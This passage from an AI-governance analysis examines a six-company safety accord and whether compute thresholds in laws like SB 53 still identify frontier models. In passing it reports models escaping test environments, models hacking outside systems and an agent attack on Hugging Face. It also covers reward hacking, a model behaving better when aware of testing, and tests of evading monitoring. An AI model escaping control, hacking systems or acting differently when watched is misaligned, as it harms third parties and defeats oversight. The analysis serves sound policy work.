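2. **An internal checking team.** It confirms that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
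3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It assesses independently whether the controls work.
4. **An independent committee of the board of directors.** It receives reports from all of the above and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

Three of the signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had disclosed that models escaped from their test environments that year. These cases show how the layers should work together. Suppose a company tests a model's hacking skill on a network that is supposed to have no internet connection. Engineers block the connection and watch for attempts to get around the block. The checking team tests the block and finds a configuration mistake. If that team misses the mistake, the outside auditor may still catch it. A month later, the board committee asks whether anyone has fixed it.

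All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, which only required them to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all". The accord goes further by calling for an outside auditor and giving directors a specific job. But Mascellino's account of it mentions no thresholds for intolerable risk and no promise to hold back a dangerous model, which were the most important parts of the Seoul text. If the accord lacks these, a company could comply with it by having excellent, repeatedly audited controls on a model that it should not have released.

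The accord also seems to include no deadline, and it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he compared the document to a constitution. Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who signed the accord, called it only "a start".

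Amodei's description is more accurate. The New York Times reported on the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu. If so, the warnings had reached people with the power to act on them. The second layer would probably not have helped, since it produces more internal warnings. The fourth might have helped if the directors had been willing to overrule the executives.

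The companies that signed the accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. Even without a new law, signing may carry some legal risk. California sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of misleading the public about its safety practices, and a company that signed the accord and then ignored it might face a similar accusation.

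Neither Mascellino nor Basu mentions a definition of "frontier models" in the accord. If the companies read the term in its usual sense, it covers more than the unpublished framework does. Meta and Nvidia have both released open models, and the accord's controls would apply to any that were advanced enough. The definition that Axios reported excludes open models, however good they are at hacking.

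## Whether a compute threshold still identifies the most capable models

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26. Their laws therefore leave out some of the models that legislators had in mind, and will probably leave out more as training becomes more efficient.

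### What Anthropic disclosed

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic in many cases used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations, and the totals include reinforcement learning. Anthropic was therefore counting roughly what SB 53 counts. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributed the figure to fast progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure was a side point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed a way for laboratories to slow their own progress.

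Anthropic did not list which models were above or below the threshold. That "most" were below it could mean little, since the company also sells small, cheap models that nobody expected to exceed 10^26 operations. More importantly, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the models below the threshold included "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". In the LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov guessed that the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, were above the threshold and that several Opus models were below it. He had earlier estimated that the Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 operations, so even a careful outsider's estimate can be off by several times.

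Kaplan also predicted that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on one model, even if it did nothing to slow its research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article. He still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning. But he argues that the compute used in a single training run no longer limits what the model can do.

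### Why less compute is enough

Better methods let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Improvements in data made training 12 times more efficient, and improvements in the models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, doubling about every 13 months. Their largest runs used a ten-millionth of the compute at the legal threshold, so the result may not hold for frontier models, but it is close to the Reason Foundation's figure of a doubling every 16 months. At that slower pace, an ability that once took 10^26 operations to reach takes 10^25 about four and a half years later.

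Progress may have been much faster recently. Researchers track it with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs could account for some of this, and the loss figures alone are not enough to separate their effect from that of better methods.

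Reinforcement learning adds ability after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had almost equal losses, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149. The two companies measure loss on different text, so their losses cannot be compared. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on the original index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length before answering.

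SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning toward its threshold, so using this method doesn't take a model outside the law. But reinforcement learning can make the threshold a worse guide to which models are most capable, because it can require little compute for the capability it adds. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cited industry estimates that all training after pretraining took 10 to 20% of a model's total training compute.

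Distillation also saves compute, because the small model gains abilities from a large one. The state laws do not clearly count the large model's operations toward the small model's total.

Finally, a developer can use compute when the model runs instead of when it is trained. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did better on many tasks when it ran for longer before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming but would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047. Running more copies of a model has a similar effect. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but under a training-compute threshold, 700 copies of a model count the same as one.

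### What forecasters expected

Before Anthropic's disclosure, many critics worried that a threshold of 10^26 operations would soon cover too many models. Epoch AI estimated in April 2025 that two public models exceeded 10^26 operations and about 30 exceeded 10^25. xAI's Grok 3 had become the first to exceed 10^26 two months earlier. The Center for Data Innovation cites an Epoch projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

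*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 81 such models by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148. The forecast assumes that the compute used for AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year and that developers will use 40% of it in 2025 and 2026 to train models for release. It divides that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in earlier years. In 2023, for example, about 90% of all training compute went to models that used at least a tenth as much as the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra.

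Nobody can score this forecast properly yet, because it runs for two more years and most companies keep their training compute secret. The assumption about growth looks reasonable. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, though that measures chips owned rather than computation done. The assumption that developers would keep putting most of their training compute into the largest runs now looks weaker. If other companies are training as Anthropic does, the true number could be near the bottom of the forecast range or below it. Some of the estimates behind the forecast may also have been too high, since McCandlish says outsiders have generally overestimated the compute behind Claude.

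Ball and Ramakrishnan expected the most powerful models of the next few years to pass any threshold set in 2025, and worried more that ordinary models would pass it too. But as chips get cheaper, a mediocre model may exceed 10^26 training operations while an efficient frontier model stays below that number.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^11 active parameters on 3 × 10^13 tokens of text. Many large models send each token through only some of their parameters, and the active parameters are the ones that do the work. By the usual rule of thumb, pretraining takes

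6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

which is a little over a third of the threshold. The developer could release this model after a small amount of further training. Call that the lighter version. Or it could spend another 7 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.06 × 10^26. This heavier version is a frontier model under SB 53, although it has exactly as many parameters and learned from the same text.

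Reinforcement learning makes up two thirds of the heavier version's total compute, compared with 10 to 20% in 2025. It also makes the total harder to predict. The heavier version crosses the threshold when its reinforcement learning is about 91% complete, so a developer could avoid the law by stopping at 85%.

Whether a model crosses the threshold can even depend on which operations count as training. During reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and then learns from the graded results. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes about six, so generation might account for roughly a quarter of the 7 × 10^25 operations. A developer that left this out would report 8.85 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning without separating the two steps, so a court would probably include both.

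Ball and Ramakrishnan list cases where compute is harder to count. A developer might use one model to write training text for another, restart a failed run from a saved copy, or try a technique that turns out not to help. A model that keeps learning after release has no obvious final total. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would count data preparation, repeated work, abandoned branches and the teacher models used for distillation, because leaving them out would let developers "game the system". If counting a teacher includes the teacher's own training, any model distilled from a frontier model would also exceed the threshold.

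SB 53 counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Chips perform 8-bit operations, which use shorter and less exact numbers, about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 on Nvidia's Rubin chips. If two companies rented the same chips for the same number of weeks, only the one using 8-bit numbers might cross the threshold.

### One model under four sets of rules

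Suppose the lighter version matches the world's best models at programming and hacking because its developer had excellent data and distilled a larger model.

| Rules | Test | Is the lighter version covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models | Yes, if the company agrees that it does |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | No |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Yes, if the larger model met the first test |
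| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Probably not |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified tests of hacking ability | Probably, if the government tests it |

The model would have met the cost condition in the original RAISE Act. If 3 × 10^26 operations cost $200 million, its 3.6 × 10^25 would cost $24 million at the same rate. New York's legislators removed the only state provision that would have covered it. Under the European Union's AI Act, the model would be presumed to pose systemic risk because its training took more than 10^25 operations, although the developer could try to rebut that by showing that it is less capable than the most advanced models.

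If the version trained with more compute had been mediocre at everything, most of these results would be reversed. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act would cover it, but the Seoul commitments and the executive order would not.

### Duties on the company and duties on the model

SB 53 imposes some duties on a company as a whole and others for each frontier model, so the duties that apply to the lighter version also depend on what other models its developer has trained.

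If the developer already counts as a large frontier developer because of another model, it has all the company-wide duties, including publishing a framework. But it does not have to publish a transparency report for the lighter version, because only frontier models require one. Its framework could probably omit the lighter version too and still comply fully, even if that version were the company's most dangerous product, because the statute defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models.

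A developer that has never trained or started to train a model above 10^26 operations is not a frontier developer, however rich it is, and none of these duties apply to it. This case would have seemed odd when Newsom signed the law, but it would become ordinary if Kaplan's prediction is right. Anthropic is probably still a large frontier developer, if Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 covered the smaller models of any company that had trained one large one, which would have solved the problem for Anthropic but not for a company that had always stayed below the threshold.

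A lower threshold would not fix every gap in SB 53. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's view that the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because they relied on a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs. The threshold is at most part of the explanation. McCandlish acknowledges that Anthropic does not know other developers' training figures, and the attack would probably not have met SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident even if every model involved had been trained with ten times the threshold compute.

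### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can fairly reply that compute was meant only as a first filter, which a developer can apply before a model is finished and can be tested. The developer or a regulator can then examine what any model it picks out can do.

This is a good argument for using compute, but not for setting the threshold at 10^26. A first filter should err toward including too many models, because a dangerous model below the threshold may get no further examination, whereas the developer of a harmless model above it only has to do some paperwork. The filter also works only while compute remains a bottleneck. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) recommends that regulators look for "new natural technical bottlenecks" as methods change and require more transparency from developers.

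### A lower threshold, or one that moves

In June 2026 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 10^26 in California's SB 53. Anthropic had called the California figure a starting point when it supported the bill. The lower threshold would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company thinks it trains models more efficiently than they do. If he is right, the proposal is hard to dismiss as an attempt to burden competitors.

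The Center for Data Innovation would object that a wide definition acts as "a compliance tax" on models that pose no catastrophic risk. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. But Anthropic's financial tests would exempt most small developers, and a large company can afford to file a few more reports.

The more serious objection is that a lower threshold would soon go out of date too. Training the lighter version took 3.6 × 10^25 operations. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, then about two and a half years later a developer could train an equally capable model with fewer than 10^25 operations.

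Legislators could instead make the threshold fall automatically. A threshold that started at 10^26 in October 2023 and halved every 16 months would have reached about 2 × 10^25 by December 2026, low enough to cover the lighter version. The rate is difficult to choose because public estimates come from small experiments and open models, while the best evidence is inside the companies, whose methods improve at different speeds. If the threshold fell too slowly, the present problem would remain, and if it fell too fast, it would eventually cover nearly every model. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could not lower the federal threshold.

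Kumar and Manning also considered tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. A rule covering models within a factor of ten of that run would include a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, a manageable number for a regulator. However, applying the rule would require knowing the size of the largest run, and the threshold would rise whenever a company trained something bigger. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next pretraining run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. That would put the threshold at 1.5 × 10^26, higher than California's, and the lighter version would be even further below it. The rule keeps the number of models steady by dropping older and smaller ones, whether or not they have become less dangerous.

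### Pretraining loss

Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss instead of compute. Each laboratory would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms and data as well as compute, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. He suggested this as a way to pace development, but legislators could also use the measure in a legal definition.

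Kaplan likes loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored lower on Anthropic's index (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have applied to the weaker model first. Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers never see it, whereas making a finished model look weak usually means selling a weak product.

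Kaplan's third worry is that a limit would push laboratories towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic compared four recent models in an automated audit of misaligned behaviour. The scores (lower is better) ranged from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2, the largest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, and 机器之心 notes that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which might have improved its behaviour. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in large pretraining runs. The GPT-4.5 example is the strongest part of Kaplan's case because OpenAI published the losses, although the capability scores are Anthropic's.

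### Capability tests

The most direct fix is to define frontier models by what they can do. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI develop a definition based on the abilities relevant to catastrophic risk, with a process for updating it. Such a definition would cover a capable model trained with less compute and exclude a mediocre one trained with more. The classified test in Executive Order 14409 already takes this approach to cyber risk.

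Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection is the strongest: if a company has legal duties only when its model shows a dangerous ability, it has a reason not to look for one. Society depends on the companies for much of what it knows about these dangers, so a rule that discouraged testing could leave everyone worse off. They add that some dangers may arise during training, when a model's abilities are hardest to measure. A legislature could reduce the first problem by requiring every large developer to test its models, but it would then need some other way to decide which developers are large.

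Government testing avoids relying on the companies but needs a capable agency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for mandatory evaluation by CAISI before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing and tools.

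Several measures together are probably better than any single test. For pacing, Kaplan suggests keeping loss as an early warning and adding general capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check unreleased models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly thinks that AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as model performance. These measures would be hard to write into a definition that companies must apply in advance, but they would suit a regulator deciding which models to examine closely.

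### Rules based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on a developer's spending rather than its models. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that companies change more slowly than models and that legislators understand spending better than training methods. Many American financial rules already set stricter requirements for larger institutions.

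This would solve the problem that Kaplan's disclosure exposed. A company that spends billions on research would be covered even if it never trained a model above 10^26. The law could also address dangers that aren't specific to any one model, such as poor protection of a valuable algorithm or careless vetting of staff. The paper suggests that companies report any major new capabilities at regular intervals, and also before any decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. Nobody would then have to decide whether an updated model counts as new.

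A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators have long experience with this tactic, and the few companies at the frontier would find it hard to hide. A worse problem is that dangerous abilities may spread to firms well below the spending threshold. If a small laboratory could distil a model that helps people make biological weapons, a rule for billion-dollar companies would not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and write that they "do not have any very good answer". They think rules for the largest developers would still be needed, because those companies would encounter new dangers first.

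They also discuss a compromise, in which training one model above a compute threshold would bring all of a company's risky activities under the law. With a threshold of 10^26, this would miss a developer that kept all its models below it. An alternative is to use company size to decide who has duties, and a low compute threshold only to decide which of that company's models need individual reports. Anthropic's proposal is similar, but a company must meet both tests before any duty applies. The proposal would cover the lighter version if a large company had trained it, but not if a start-up had trained the same model.
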